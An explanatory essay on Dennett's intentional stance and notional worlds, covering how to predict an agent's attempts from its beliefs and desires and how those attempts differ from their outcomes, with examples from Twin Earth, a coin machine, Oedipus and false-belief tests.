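# Dennett's notional worlds and the intentional stance: predicting what a system will try to do

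## What is the intentional stance, and how does it yield a prediction?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a person, animal or machine will do. The predictor treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method in 1971 and defended it for the rest of his career. People routinely use it on one another, mostly without noticing. Dennett wanted to know why it works so well and how far it applies beyond people.

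Philosophers use "intentional" to describe things that are about something, such as a belief about icebergs, and not to mean "on purpose" (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). What a belief is about depends on how the believer thinks of the object. Suppose Jones is the Mad Strangler. A man who believes that Jones is harmless does not thereby believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. A predictor who forgets this will expect the man to bolt the door when Jones knocks, but he will probably let Jones in. Dennett later developed the idea of a notional world, the world as the agent takes it to be, for such cases.

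Dennett's main texts on the intentional stance appeared between 1971 and 1987. *Intentional Systems* (1971), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, set out the basic distinctions with a chess computer as the running example. *True Believers* (1981) described the method step by step and tied it to a claim about what it is to have a belief. Dennett discussed notional worlds in a much longer essay, *Beyond belief* (1982). The 1981 and 1982 essays were reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the collection that made the name familiar, and the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Daniel C. Dennett* lists a new set of "Reflections" by Dennett on each of them. The 1971 paper had already been reprinted in his earlier collection, *Brainstorms* (1978).

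### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways that someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move.

A predictor who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. A cook does this in a modest way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. For the chess computer, it would mean knowing the condition of every component, adding the electrical energy from the opponent's typing, and tracing the effects through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables, and Dennett thought the labour pointless. The physical stance is useful for the same machine in simpler cases, such as predicting that it won't respond to typing when it is unplugged.

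From the design stance, the predictor ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it works as its makers designed it to. A predictor who has the program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the exact move, provided nothing breaks. The description can be coarse or fine. One engineer might treat the machine as parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, another as multipliers and dividers, and another as transistors and switches, but each relies on every part doing its job. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock. They see that it is set for seven and expect it to ring at seven, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The stance also works for natural objects, since natural selection produces things with functions too. A gardener who prunes hard and expects denser foliage relies on how the plant works without knowing its chemistry.

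By 1971, Dennett reported, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. A player facing one could do better by taking the intentional stance, which means asking what the best move would be. The player needs to know the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and what information it has, but not its circuits or code. That information certainly includes where the pieces stand and may include its opponent's weakness for certain exchanges. Suppose the player has left a knight where the computer can capture it, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. The player predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone because, in the stance's terms, it knows that taking the knight would lose the rook and does not want to lose it.

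The prediction is often less exact than a design-stance prediction would be. Sometimes one move is plainly best and the predictor can name it. More often, as Dennett noted in 1981, a position offers a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, and the predictor can use the stance to identify those. This is still a large gain for someone who knows nothing about the program. Similarly, nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech from her beliefs and desires, but an observer may be very confident that she will side with the unions against her party.

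The machine stays the same when the predictor changes stance. Dennett noted that one person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. A physical-stance prediction assumes only the laws of nature and an accurate description of the machine. The design stance adds the assumption that nothing has broken, and the intentional stance adds the further assumption that the design is good enough for the machine to find the sensible move. Each added assumption saves the predictor an enormous amount of work, but the prediction can be wrong if that assumption is false.

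Dennett acknowledged that this makes the predictions precarious. The player may not know what information the machine has, there may be no single best move, or the player may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last problem has grown since he wrote, because chess programs now beat every human player, and a person looking for the best move will often miss the one the program finds.

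### From beliefs and desires to a predicted action

*True Believers* describes the procedure. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs, and next what desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor reasons from these to what the agent ought to do, and predicts that the agent will do it.

In an example from the 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and a piece of cheese at the one on its right. Because the mouse can see both, the predictor credits it with the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right. Because it must eat and avoid being eaten, the predictor also credits it with desires to get the cheese and keep away from the cat. Going right satisfies both desires, so the predictor expects the mouse to go right, without knowing anything about its brain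 or its training.

In this procedure, a "belief" is any information, true or false, that the agent has in a form that can guide what it does, whether or not the agent would declare it. The facts in an encyclopedia do not count as beliefs of an owner who cannot read its language, because they do not help anyone predict his behaviour. A "desire" is any goal or preference that the agent's actions serve, from staying alive to winning a pawn. Dennett did not mind if a reader preferred to speak of the computer's "belief-analogues" or its information store, since the choice of term does not change the prediction. Whether a machine that people can predict in this way really has beliefs is disputed, but the predictor does not have to settle that first.

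In 1981, Dennett proposed a working rule for deciding which beliefs an agent ought to have, which is to credit it with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily find out how many people there wear glasses, but will normally have no belief about it because the number doesn't affect their interests. But if a man watched somebody load a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he did not know it was loaded.

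The rule credits people with somewhat too many beliefs, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. To attribute a false belief, the predictor needs a specific account of how the error arose, such as an illusion, a lapse of memory or a lie. That account will consist mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next bar stool is right that he is in a bar, that there is a stool beside him, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett suggested that the rule accounts for all but a small portion of anyone's beliefs, "say, less than ten percent". The figure is only a manner of speaking, since he doubted that anyone could devise an agreed way of counting beliefs.

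Desires come from the agent's needs or its purpose. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain, procreation and entertainment. The predictor then adds whatever the agent believes is good for it or is the best means to something else it wants. A desire that harms the agent needs a special explanation, much as a false belief does. An artifact's goals come from its purpose. Dennett and Haugeland described the chess computer's goal of defeating its opponent as artificial and derived.

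When agents can talk, what they say gives the predictor more evidence, though it can be slightly misleading. Only by speaking could someone let others know that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But language also pushes people to be more exact than their desires are. Dennett imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" Whatever number the customer gives, he did not want that number of beans before the question came. His answer is good evidence of roughly what he wants, but not of how specific his desire was.

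The last step, from beliefs and desires to an action, depends on the rationality assumption, which is that the agent mostly believes and does what its evidence and desires make reasonable. Without this assumption, a list of the agent's beliefs would rule out no behaviour. A mouse could believe that there is a cat to the left and that it had better not go where the cat is, and still be as likely as not to go left. Dennett recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the agent's conduct requires. In practice the predictor need only assume that the agent will see those consequences of its beliefs that matter for what it is about to do. In that essay, Dennett set aside the harder problem of how to proceed when an agent persistently reasons badly.

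The rationality assumption also explains why these predictions reveal very little about the machinery inside the agent. Dennett wagered that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet is safe because thirty-five is the right answer and mathematicians are generally able and willing to give right answers. It would be equally safe with Martian mathematicians, whose brains might have nothing in common with human ones. Dennett concluded that success with the intentional stance neither confirms nor refutes any particular account of how the system works.

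Dennett called anything whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts an intentional system. The predictor needs to work out the agent's beliefs and desires from its situation before looking at what it does, because a correct prediction is informative only if it could have been wrong. Without this order, the definition would seem to let in too much. A lecturer could credit his lectern with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that the lecturer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit.

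### Attempts and outcomes

Strictly speaking, the procedure predicts what the agent will try to do, described as the agent sees it. The outcome is what results from that attempt in the actual world.

A telephone call in *True Believers* shows the difference between predicting an attempt and predicting its outcome. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, and an eavesdropper gathers from her half of the conversation that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The eavesdropper can now predict with great confidence that the caller will try to buy wine and drive home with the boss. Dennett's eavesdropper goes further and predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. Dennett called this prediction a bit risky but a good bet. The extra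 risk comes from things that neither party to the call has in mind. The shop may have closed early, an accident may have blocked the road, or the caller may try to buy wine but pick up a mislabelled bottle of grape juice.

Ten years earlier, Dennett had used the same gap against the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Suppose a trainer rewards a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures, then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. If the training had tied the man's behaviour to the actual lengths, the illusion would not affect him, but anyone would expect him to press the button under the line that looks longer. Dennett did not run this experiment, so his argument depends on the reader's confidence about the result. That confidence seems well placed because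 the illusion is so dependable.

### Changing stance when a prediction fails

When a person does something unexpected, observers usually look for another explanation before concluding that he is irrational. Dennett observed that they first look for something he did not know, supposing that he must not have heard or does not speak English. They may also decide that he cares about something more or less than they had thought. These changes stay within the intentional stance. Similarly, a chess player who finds that the computer regularly overlooks a certain kind of threat can lower her estimate of its skill and still predict its moves from its goals.

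These repairs become clumsy as they pile up. Once the predictor has to list, subject by subject, where the agent reasons well and where it does not, beliefs and desires contribute little to her predictions. She is in effect predicting from observed patterns in how the agent responds, and so has moved to the design stance. Predictions from the design stance cover only what a thing does in working order, though they may still be usable if the fault is small. Someone who notices that an alarm clock runs ten minutes slow can still say when it will ring. But to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium, Dennett wrote, one has to go back to the physical stance. Predicting what a chess computer will do in flood water likewise requires facts about water and electricity, because its goals and program no longer help.

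## What is a notional world, and how can an observer describe one?

A notional world is the world as an agent takes it to be, described without assuming that anything in it exists. When a child hangs up a stocking on Christmas Eve, the child's notional world includes a man who will come in the night and fill it. An observer can report this without believing in Santa Claus, and a list of what exists would leave out the child's reason for hanging up the stocking. The computer scientist John McCarthy gives this example in his notes *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990), and adds that the child is right to infer that there will be goodies in the stocking.

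Dennett wrote *Beyond belief* in response to an argument that had convinced many philosophers that what people believe depends partly on surroundings they may know nothing about. If so, an observer who reports someone's beliefs in the ordinary way may be reporting more than that person's own view of the world.

### Twin Earth

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives a version set in 1750, before anyone knew the chemical structure of water. Oscar lives on Earth. Twin Earth is identical to Earth, down to a duplicate of Oscar, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, a different substance that neither man could tell apart from H2O. Both men say "Water is wet". Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, because that is what he has been drinking and talking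 about all his life. Twin Oscar has never encountered H2O, so his word refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Other philosophers extended the point from words to beliefs. Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar, who is the same on the inside, has a belief about XYZ.

Since human bodies are mostly water, the two men could not be exact duplicates. Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as swapping elms with beeches or aluminium with molybdenum. In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), written about a draft of the essay, McCarthy objected that no possible compound could differ from water and still fool a layman, though he allowed that "Gold can be faked pretty well". The argument needs only two different things that the people concerned cannot tell apart, so fake gold is enough.

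What a person believes can also depend on how other people use words. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. But if everyone around him had used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, the same man in the same inner condition would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

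Philosophers distinguish between wide and narrow content. Wide content is what a state represents when the agent's actual surroundings help to determine it. Narrow content is the part of what a state represents that depends only on the agent's internal make-up, so any exact duplicate of the agent would share it. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's beliefs differ in wide content but have the same narrow content, if narrow content exists, which some philosophers deny.

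The distinction matters to a predictor because Oscar and his twin behave alike. When thirsty, each walks to the stream and drinks, and an observer who knew no chemistry would predict both equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that the contents that explain behaviour must therefore be narrow. He reasoned that beliefs cause actions because of what they represent, and that a thing's causal powers depend only on the thing itself. For example, if an astronaut on the Moon easily lifts a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot, that doesn't show the astronaut is stronger, since a fair test would put both in the same place. Burge replied that people often classify causes by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor later gave up the idea that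 psychology needs narrow content.

A story by the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrates a more practical reason to describe notional worlds. Pierre grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to England, learns English from the people around him, and decides that London is not pretty. He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. Described by their wide contents, his beliefs contradict each other, and the rationality assumption seems to fail, although Pierre has not reasoned badly. But his notional world contains two cities, a pretty one and an ugly one. An observer who describes it that way can still predict what he will do, and would not be surprised if he wanted to leave London and saved up for a holiday in Londres.

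The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker agreed that Pierre's case calls for a description of the world according to Pierre. But he denied that such a description has to be narrow, because he thought that how the world is according to a thinker also depends on the thinker's surroundings. Dennett wanted a notional world to describe things from the agent's point of view and to stay the same as long as the agent's internal state does. These are separate requirements, and the prediction about Pierre's holiday relies on the first.

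### From an organism to its world

Dennett's procedure first isolates what the organism itself contributes to its beliefs. The observer considers the organism's current state, including everything its past has left in its brain and body, but ignores where it is and how it came to be that way.

To say what an organism contributes to its beliefs, an observer needs some general knowledge of the kinds of world that organisms live in, as well as knowledge of the organism itself. *What's in the head* (2025), a course handout on a 1989 paper by Stalnaker, explains his comparison with footprints. A footprint is a mark that a foot has made. Someone who wanted to describe only the sand might define a "narrow footprint" as a foot-shaped dent, whatever caused it. This definition drops the particular foot, but nobody could apply it without knowing what shape feet normally are, which is not a fact about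 the sand. If the original notion had also covered the prints of hooves and paws, the dents would have no one shape in common, and the narrowed notion would be of little use.

In Dennett's second step, the observer uses that knowledge to ask which environment the organism, as it is now, is best fitted for. Similarly, a zoologist might infer from an unfamiliar specimen's webbed feet that it lives near water. The answer to Dennett's question also depends on what the organism has learned and noticed, so it can change from one minute to the next.

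The last step is to treat that environment as the organism's notional world. Dennett's mouse, with a cat on its left and cheese on its right, is in an inner state that suits it to surroundings laid out that way. If someone had put out a stuffed cat and painted wax instead, and the mouse could not tell the difference, it would be in the same inner state, so its notional world would still contain a cat and cheese.

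Many possible environments would suit the mouse equally well, because its state leaves open details such as how many chairs are in the next room. The procedure therefore picks out a set of possible worlds rather than a single one, and the narrow contents of the mouse's beliefs are the propositions true in all of them. Each world also needs a marker for the agent's own place and time, which makes it what philosophers call a centred world. Information about a cat is useful to the mouse only if it places the cat in relation to the mouse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two exact duplicates in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250". One is right, and the other is in room 251. A plan of the building would not explain the difference unless it showed which duplicate was having the thought.

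Dennett compared a notional world with the world of a novel. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street while knowing that he never existed. The stories also include real places such as London, and may get them wrong. They leave most questions open, such as how many hairs Holmes had on his head. An observer can likewise describe what is true in a notional world without saying which of its inhabitants exist, and she should add no details that the agent's state doesn't determine. She has no text to consult, though, so to describe a mouse's notional world she has to work it out from how the animal is made and what it is ready to do.

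Dennett's observer can describe a notional world by saying what the best-fitting environments are like, and the agent does not have to answer questions or even have a language. This gives his proposal some advantages over its rivals. Fodor suggested that a narrow content is a rule that yields a wide content for each environment in which the agent might have acquired its beliefs. The rule for Oscar's belief yields H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But Fodor accepted that nobody could put such a content into English, because English words have wide contents. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a fully described scenario, supposes that it is how things actually are, and works out whether the agent's thought would then be true. This is a natural way to explore a person's beliefs but is hard to apply to an animal.

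The agent also doesn't need to have sentences in its head. In *Get Real*, a long reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) rejected the idea that everything a mind represents must be encoded in symbols. He referred back to an example in *Beyond belief* of having a "thing about redheads". A man can be disposed to react differently to redheads without having an explicit opinion of them stored in his brain. On Dennett's view, the way someone is built can contribute to the content of his mind just as an explicit belief can.

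### A coin machine in Panama

The procedure is easiest to follow with a very simple system. In the mid-1980s, Dennett described an American soft-drink machine with a device built to accept quarters and reject other objects. He called the device a two-bitser, since "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When it accepts a coin, it enters a physical state that he labelled Q. Its makers and owners treat Q as meaning that a genuine US quarter has just arrived. Some worthless slugs also put the device into Q. Its owners call those cases mistakes only because they want it to detect quarters and not slugs.

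Somebody then ships the device to Panama. Dennett had learned from a coin dealer that standard vending machines could not tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because the two coins had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material. American mints had struck the balboas from the same stock. The device therefore works as before, but in Panama the balboas are the right coins and a US quarter counts as a slug.

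If the device takes anything to be so, it takes it that an object with those physical properties has come in. This is the same in both countries, though the object is usually a quarter in the United States and a balboa in Panama. Moving the device to Panama changes nothing inside it, and a detector built to order for the Panamanian government could be physically identical. Dennett then gave the device a rudimentary memory, a counter that stood at 1,435,792 after ten years of service in the United States, and asked whether that would make its first acceptance in Panama a mistaken report of a US quarter. He thought the answer depended on why the device was there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise had chosen it for its ability to detect balboas, it was identifying balboas correctly from the first coin. If it had arrived by accident, its first acceptance would mean nothing. These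 facts bear on the wide content of the device's state, but an observer can ignore them when predicting whether it will accept the next coin.

The American and Panamanian environments suit the device equally well, as they should, because its notional world should not contain a difference that the device cannot detect. But an environment full of slugs would suit it too, if its purpose were to collect slugs. The observer has to know what a thing is for before she can ask where it would do well, so Dennett's procedure cannot find an agent's beliefs without some prior idea of its aims. An animal's needs provide that idea. McCarthy discussed a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. He thought that an observer could describe the frog's world as containing either flies or only dark specks, but that calling the frog an eater of dark objects explained less about it than saying that it wants to satisfy its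 hunger.

Many descriptions fit the coin device because so little goes on inside it. McCarthy thought a person would be different, and he compared the observer's task to breaking a code. Once a cryptographer has found a reading that makes sense of a long message, there is almost no chance that a quite different one would too. McCarthy thought a second predictive interpretation of someone's whole structure of beliefs was less likely than all the oxygen suddenly rushing away from the observer's lungs. He gave no calculation for people, and in 1980 he wrote more modestly that it would almost certainly be impossible in practice either to find a substantially different interpretation or to prove that there was none.

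Dennett applied the lesson of the coin device to people. Suppose Jones wakes up on a planet that has schmorses where Earth has horses, and looks out of the window at a schmorse. Only a trained biologist with special apparatus could tell the two animals apart. Dennett thought there need not be a fact about whether Jones now believes he sees a horse or a schmorse, though Fodor and others insisted there must be one, however hard to discover. Whoever is right, the observer can describe Jones's notional world as containing an animal outside the window with everything Jones would look for in a horse.

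### Tom and the two pizza parlours

A person, unlike the coin device, usually has a view about where he is, and that view can be wrong. Dennett gave an example in *Beyond belief*. Tom goes to a Shakey's Pizza Parlor in Costa Mesa, California, and carves his initials on the wall of the men's room. His friends drug his drink and take him to a similar Shakey's in Westwood, where he wakes up without knowing that he has moved. McCarthy (1989) summarised the resulting puzzle in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*. Tom believes that he has carved his initials on the men's room wall, which could be a true belief about the wall in Costa Mesa or a false one about the wall in Westwood.

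In Tom's notional world there is only one parlour. He has been in it all evening, and his initials are on the wall of its men's room. In the actual world there are two parlours. He left his initials in one and is now in the other, the Westwood Shakey's, so his notional parlour partly resembles each. An observer who describes things this way can predict what Tom will do without deciding which parlour his belief is really about. If the people at the next table doubt his story, he will lead them to the Westwood men's room.

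McCarthy thought that the question of which room the belief was about might have no answer. He compared the case to the specification sheet for a flip-flop, an electronic component that stores one bit. The manufacturer guarantees how the component will behave only if the customer keeps to certain voltages and timings. People can usually say what a belief is about because believers are seldom in Tom's position. His friends drugged him and moved him between matching restaurants, which took him outside the conditions in which the question normally has an answer. McCarthy saw no real conflict between this and Dennett's own position.

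Suppose somebody now tells Tom what has happened. McCarthy observed in his notes on Dennett's book that Tom would reorient himself quickly and would seem to need only that one fact. Most of what he remembers about the evening can stay the same, and the main change is to the marker for where he is. His notional world gains a second parlour, with Tom in it and his initials somewhere else, so he will no longer expect to find them down the hall.

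McCarthy treated Tom's quick recovery as a design problem. An engineer should store a robot's information so that one correction is enough, as it is for Tom, and the robot doesn't have to revise thousands of sentences. He suggested recording facts relative to a context, so that the robot could keep as many of them as possible when it found that the context had changed. In his earlier comments on the draft, he had proposed another method. The program would assume by default that a name used in two places stands for the same thing, and would replace it with two names when it learned otherwise. Nobody could correct the coin device in this way, because none of its states represents where it is.

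### Quills, reflexes and homicidal maniacs

Stalnaker objected that the environment an organism is best fitted for does not reliably match what it believes. As *What's in the head* summarises his objection, the best-fitting worlds often look like worlds in which the organism has what it wants, whether or not its beliefs are true there. Suppose a man believes a homicidal maniac is trying to kill him. He would do far better in a world without the maniac, but a description of the world as he believes it to be has to include one.

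Dennett partly answered this in his essay by saying that the environment can be nasty, provided that the organism is prepared for its nastiness. Stalnaker recognised that this was the better reading of Dennett, on which an organism best fits the worlds it is best prepared to cope with. A man who has bolted his doors and hidden the kitchen knives is prepared for a maniac, and his precautions would be wasted in a world without one. This reading therefore correctly puts the maniac back in his notional world.

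This does not help with Stalnaker's other example, a porcupine. Its quills fit it for a world with predators in it, but the porcupine may be unaware of predators, in which case they do not belong in the world as it takes it to be. If anything, the talk of coping makes matters worse, because quills prepare the porcupine very well for being attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar cases among people. A baby that touches something hot jerks its hand away, which is useful only in a world where heat does damage, but it does not follow that the baby believes that heat does damage. Someone with martial arts training is likewise ready for attackers she does not believe exist.

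These examples cause trouble because Dennett wanted an organism's whole make-up to help determine its notional world. That would include a man's thing about redheads, even if no sentence in his brain expressed it. But the porcupine's quills are also part of its make-up, so by this standard they would help determine its notional world too.

An observer can deal with most of these cases by counting only what guides the agent's choices, which fits Dennett's broad notion of belief. The quills of an unsuspecting porcupine do not affect where it goes. If it smelled a predator and turned its back, the danger would be guiding its choice. The martial artist's training will affect what she does if someone attacks her, but a belief that someone was waiting for her would already have changed her route home. The baby is a harder case because its reflex does control what it does. But the reflex produces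 only one response, while a child who believed that heat was harmful would also keep away from the stove and might warn her little brother about it.

This repair is good enough for predicting what a porcupine will do. But it weakens Dennett's philosophical account, because the observer now relies on an understanding of how beliefs work that did not come from asking which environment suits the animal. Fit with an environment can no longer explain by itself what narrow content is. The procedure also describes an agent's view of the world as a whole and does not identify which of its inner states carries which belief. This hardly matters for most predictions. An observer can predict where the mouse will go without knowing which part of its brain carries its beliefs about the cat.

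Stalnaker doubted the whole project of purifying descriptions of the mind in this way, and saw no reason to expect a full explanation of what he did in Boston to leave out Boston. The philosophers Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made a more technical case in *Narrow Content* (2018). They accepted that one could assign narrow contents to thoughts but doubted that any such assignment would be theoretically useful. They thought a useful assignment should at least settle whether a thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs. Narrow contents, they argued, can do this only if one adopts an artificial notion of content. This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes thoughts true, but less serious for an observer predicting what Tom will do next, since she already knows that his belief about his location is false.

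In *Get Real*, Dennett admitted that he had left the idea of notional worlds "rather vague and impressionistic" in the original essay, and he credited the philosopher Stephen White with sharpening it to meet many objections. White had been thinking about colour experience, and concluded that an account based on what people can discriminate looked much less inadequate once one considered the full range of their skills. Dennett applauded this conclusion. He did not want to tackle the more elaborate counterexamples himself, such as one about amnesiacs in a blinding snowstorm who think that a bear is attacking them, and was glad to let White answer those.

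### Gaps and contradictions

If an observer describes a notional world as a set of possible worlds, every world in the set must be complete and consistent. McCarthy saw no reason to insist on this. His most useful suggestion, from 1980, was "I think notional worlds are partial worlds". He thought that a partial world could have properties that no complete world could consistently have.

His example was someone wondering whether 189 is prime. Since 189 equals 27 times 7, it is not prime in any possible world. An observer who uses a set of possible worlds therefore has to describe the person as though the question were already settled, which would make it hard to understand why he has picked up a pencil and started dividing. McCarthy proposed that it might be worth imagining a partial world in which 189 is prime. Such a world could include the fact that 189 is odd and leave out the result of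 dividing it by 7. Filling in the rest of the arithmetic would produce a contradiction, but the person who is wondering has not filled it in.

The comparison with novels fits this suggestion better than it fits a set of complete worlds. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another. Most readers never notice the contradiction, and readers do not conclude from it that every statement is true in the stories. In the same way, an observer can allow a contradiction into an agent's notional world for as long as the agent has not noticed it. She cannot allow too many, because if she could credit the agent with any contradiction, her description would fit anything the agent did. She also has to keep revising the description as the agent notices things. If the person with the pencil adds up the digits of 189, gets 18 and remembers the rule about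 dividing by three, she should expect him to stop wondering and put the pencil down.

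## Why does an agent's own view predict its attempts better than their results?

Dennett opens *True Believers* with a story by W. Somerset Maugham, narrated by Death. A merchant's servant comes back frightened from the market in Baghdad, where a woman jostled him. He saw that she was Death and thought she was threatening him. He borrows his master's horse and gallops to Samarra, where he expects Death not to find him. The merchant then goes to the market and asks Death why she threatened his servant. She replies that she was only surprised to see the servant in Baghdad, since she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

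Anyone who heard the servant's account could predict that he would ride away. He believed that Death was in Baghdad and meant him harm, he wanted to live, and his master had a horse. But nobody could work out from those beliefs and desires that he would meet Death in Samarra, because that depended on an appointment he knew nothing about. Death, by contrast, was sure where he would be that night but, judging from her surprise, had no idea how he would get there.

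In the servant's notional world, the world as he takes it to be, Samarra is safe. Dennett described in one essay how a predictor reasons from beliefs and desires to an action, and in another how to describe an agent's notional world. Together, the essays suggest that an agent's notional world and desires determine what it will try to do, while the actual world helps determine the result. This formulation is reconstructed from the two essays, not quoted from Dennett.

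There is a causal reason to think that an agent's own view predicts its attempts better than their results. In setting out Fodor's argument for narrow content, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the environment seems able to affect what people do only by first affecting the people themselves. The appointment in Samarra had no effect on the servant's eyes or ears, so it could not influence which road he chose, but it could still affect what happened to him when he arrived. An agent can even act on something that doesn't exist, as a child does by hanging up a stocking for Santa Claus.

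### Oedipus and the queen of Thebes

In the Greek legend, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He believes the king and queen of Corinth, who raised him, are his parents, so he stays away from Corinth. He goes to Thebes and marries its widowed queen, Jocasta, who is his real mother.

Oedipus sets out to marry the queen of a grateful city, and his attempt is easy to predict under that description. He doesn't know that the queen, Jocasta, is his mother. His notional world contains two women, a mother in Corinth and a queen in Thebes, while the actual Jocasta is both mother and queen. An observer who knew the family history could easily mispredict the attempt, because Oedipus wants very much not to marry his mother and the observer might expect him to keep away from Jocasta.

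In his notes on Dennett's book, McCarthy concluded from the Oedipus example that any representation of beliefs must distinguish the belief that it is desirable to marry Jocasta from the belief that it is desirable to marry Oedipus's mother. He thought a robot could do this with a logical language he had devised for reasoning about concepts.

If Oedipus married Jocasta, then he married his mother, whatever he thought he was doing, but it does not follow from his trying to marry Jocasta that he tried to marry his mother. The same is true of beliefs, as in Dennett and Haugeland's case of Jones and the Mad Strangler. An observer can therefore describe an outcome in any terms that are true of it, but to predict an attempt she has to use terms that capture how the agent sees it.

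Ordinary reports often mix the two kinds of description. McCarthy's example was "Tom wants to have an affair with Bill's wife", which may mean that Tom wants the woman only as Bill's wife, however we describe Bill. If so, Tom may lose interest if the couple divorces. An observer who thought he wanted that particular woman would expect him to keep pursuing her.

The audience at a play about Oedipus knows both what he believes and who Jocasta is, so it can predict that he will propose to the queen and that he will marry his mother by doing so. To predict an outcome, an observer needs to combine the agent's view with facts the agent may not have.

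### Putting numbers on the gap

A standard piece of probability theory shows how the two fit together:

P(outcome) = sum over attempts of P(attempt | beliefs, desires) × P(outcome | attempt, actual world)

The vertical bar means "given". The observer lists everything the agent might try, with no overlaps. For each attempt, she multiplies the probability that the agent will try it by the probability that trying it would produce the outcome, then adds up the products. The agent's notional world bears on the first probability, and the actual world bears on the second.

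The formula assumes that the agent's beliefs affect the outcome only through what the agent attempts. This is reasonable if the list of attempts is detailed enough. A man who doubts that a jammed window will open may push it less hard than a confident man, so the observer should list a weak push and a hard push separately.

Take an invented case. An agent wants its keys, which are in one of two drawers. The observer knows it well enough to say that it will open drawer A first with probability 0.95 and drawer B otherwise. But other people use the keys too, and they leave them in A 40% of the time and in B the other 60%, whatever the agent believes. If the observer has to say which drawer the agent will open first, she says A and is right 95% of the time. The probability that it finds the keys at the first try is

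0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41.

Her best guess is therefore that the first try will fail, and she is right only 59% of the time. She can predict the agent's choice almost perfectly, but her guess about whether it will succeed is only a little better than a coin toss.

In this set-up, she cannot predict the result more reliably than the attempt, even if the keys are usually where the agent looks. The agent's first try succeeds with probability 0.95 when the keys are in A and 0.05 when they are in B, so its overall chance of success lies between those figures. If people left the keys in A 99% of the time, that chance would be about 0.94, still slightly below 0.95.

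The gap closes if the observer looks in the drawers beforehand. She predicts success when she sees the keys in A and failure when she sees them in B, and she is right 95% of the time in each case. The agent's choice is no different, but she now knows where the keys are, and the result depends on that.

Suppose instead that the agent looks beforehand, so it always opens the right drawer, but the observer does not look. Her best guess is that it will open B, where the keys are 60% of the time, but she can be certain that the first try will succeed. The result is easier for her to predict than the attempt because she knows only that the agent's beliefs are true, not what they are. If she knew what the agent had seen, she would predict the attempt perfectly too. An agent's own view therefore predicts its attempts better than their results when the observer knows what the agent believes but does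 not know whether those beliefs are true.

### Where will Maxi look?

Someone who knows where the keys are can predict where a well-informed agent will look for them, without considering the agent's beliefs. A researcher testing whether a child or an animal uses beliefs to predict behaviour therefore needs it to predict the actions of an agent who is mistaken.

Dennett helped to bring this point into psychology. In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to others. They had shown a chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she tended to choose the photograph of the solution. But she might have been thinking about how to get bananas rather than about what the person wanted or believed. In a commentary, Dennett called for cases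 of false belief and gave the example of a Punch and Judy show. Punch is about to throw a box over a cliff and thinks Judy is inside, but the children saw her climb out while his back was turned. They squeal with delight before he throws it, which Dennett took as very good evidence that they understand his mistake. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman made similar suggestions in the same journal. An AI system that mistakes a real setting for a test is in something like Punch's position.

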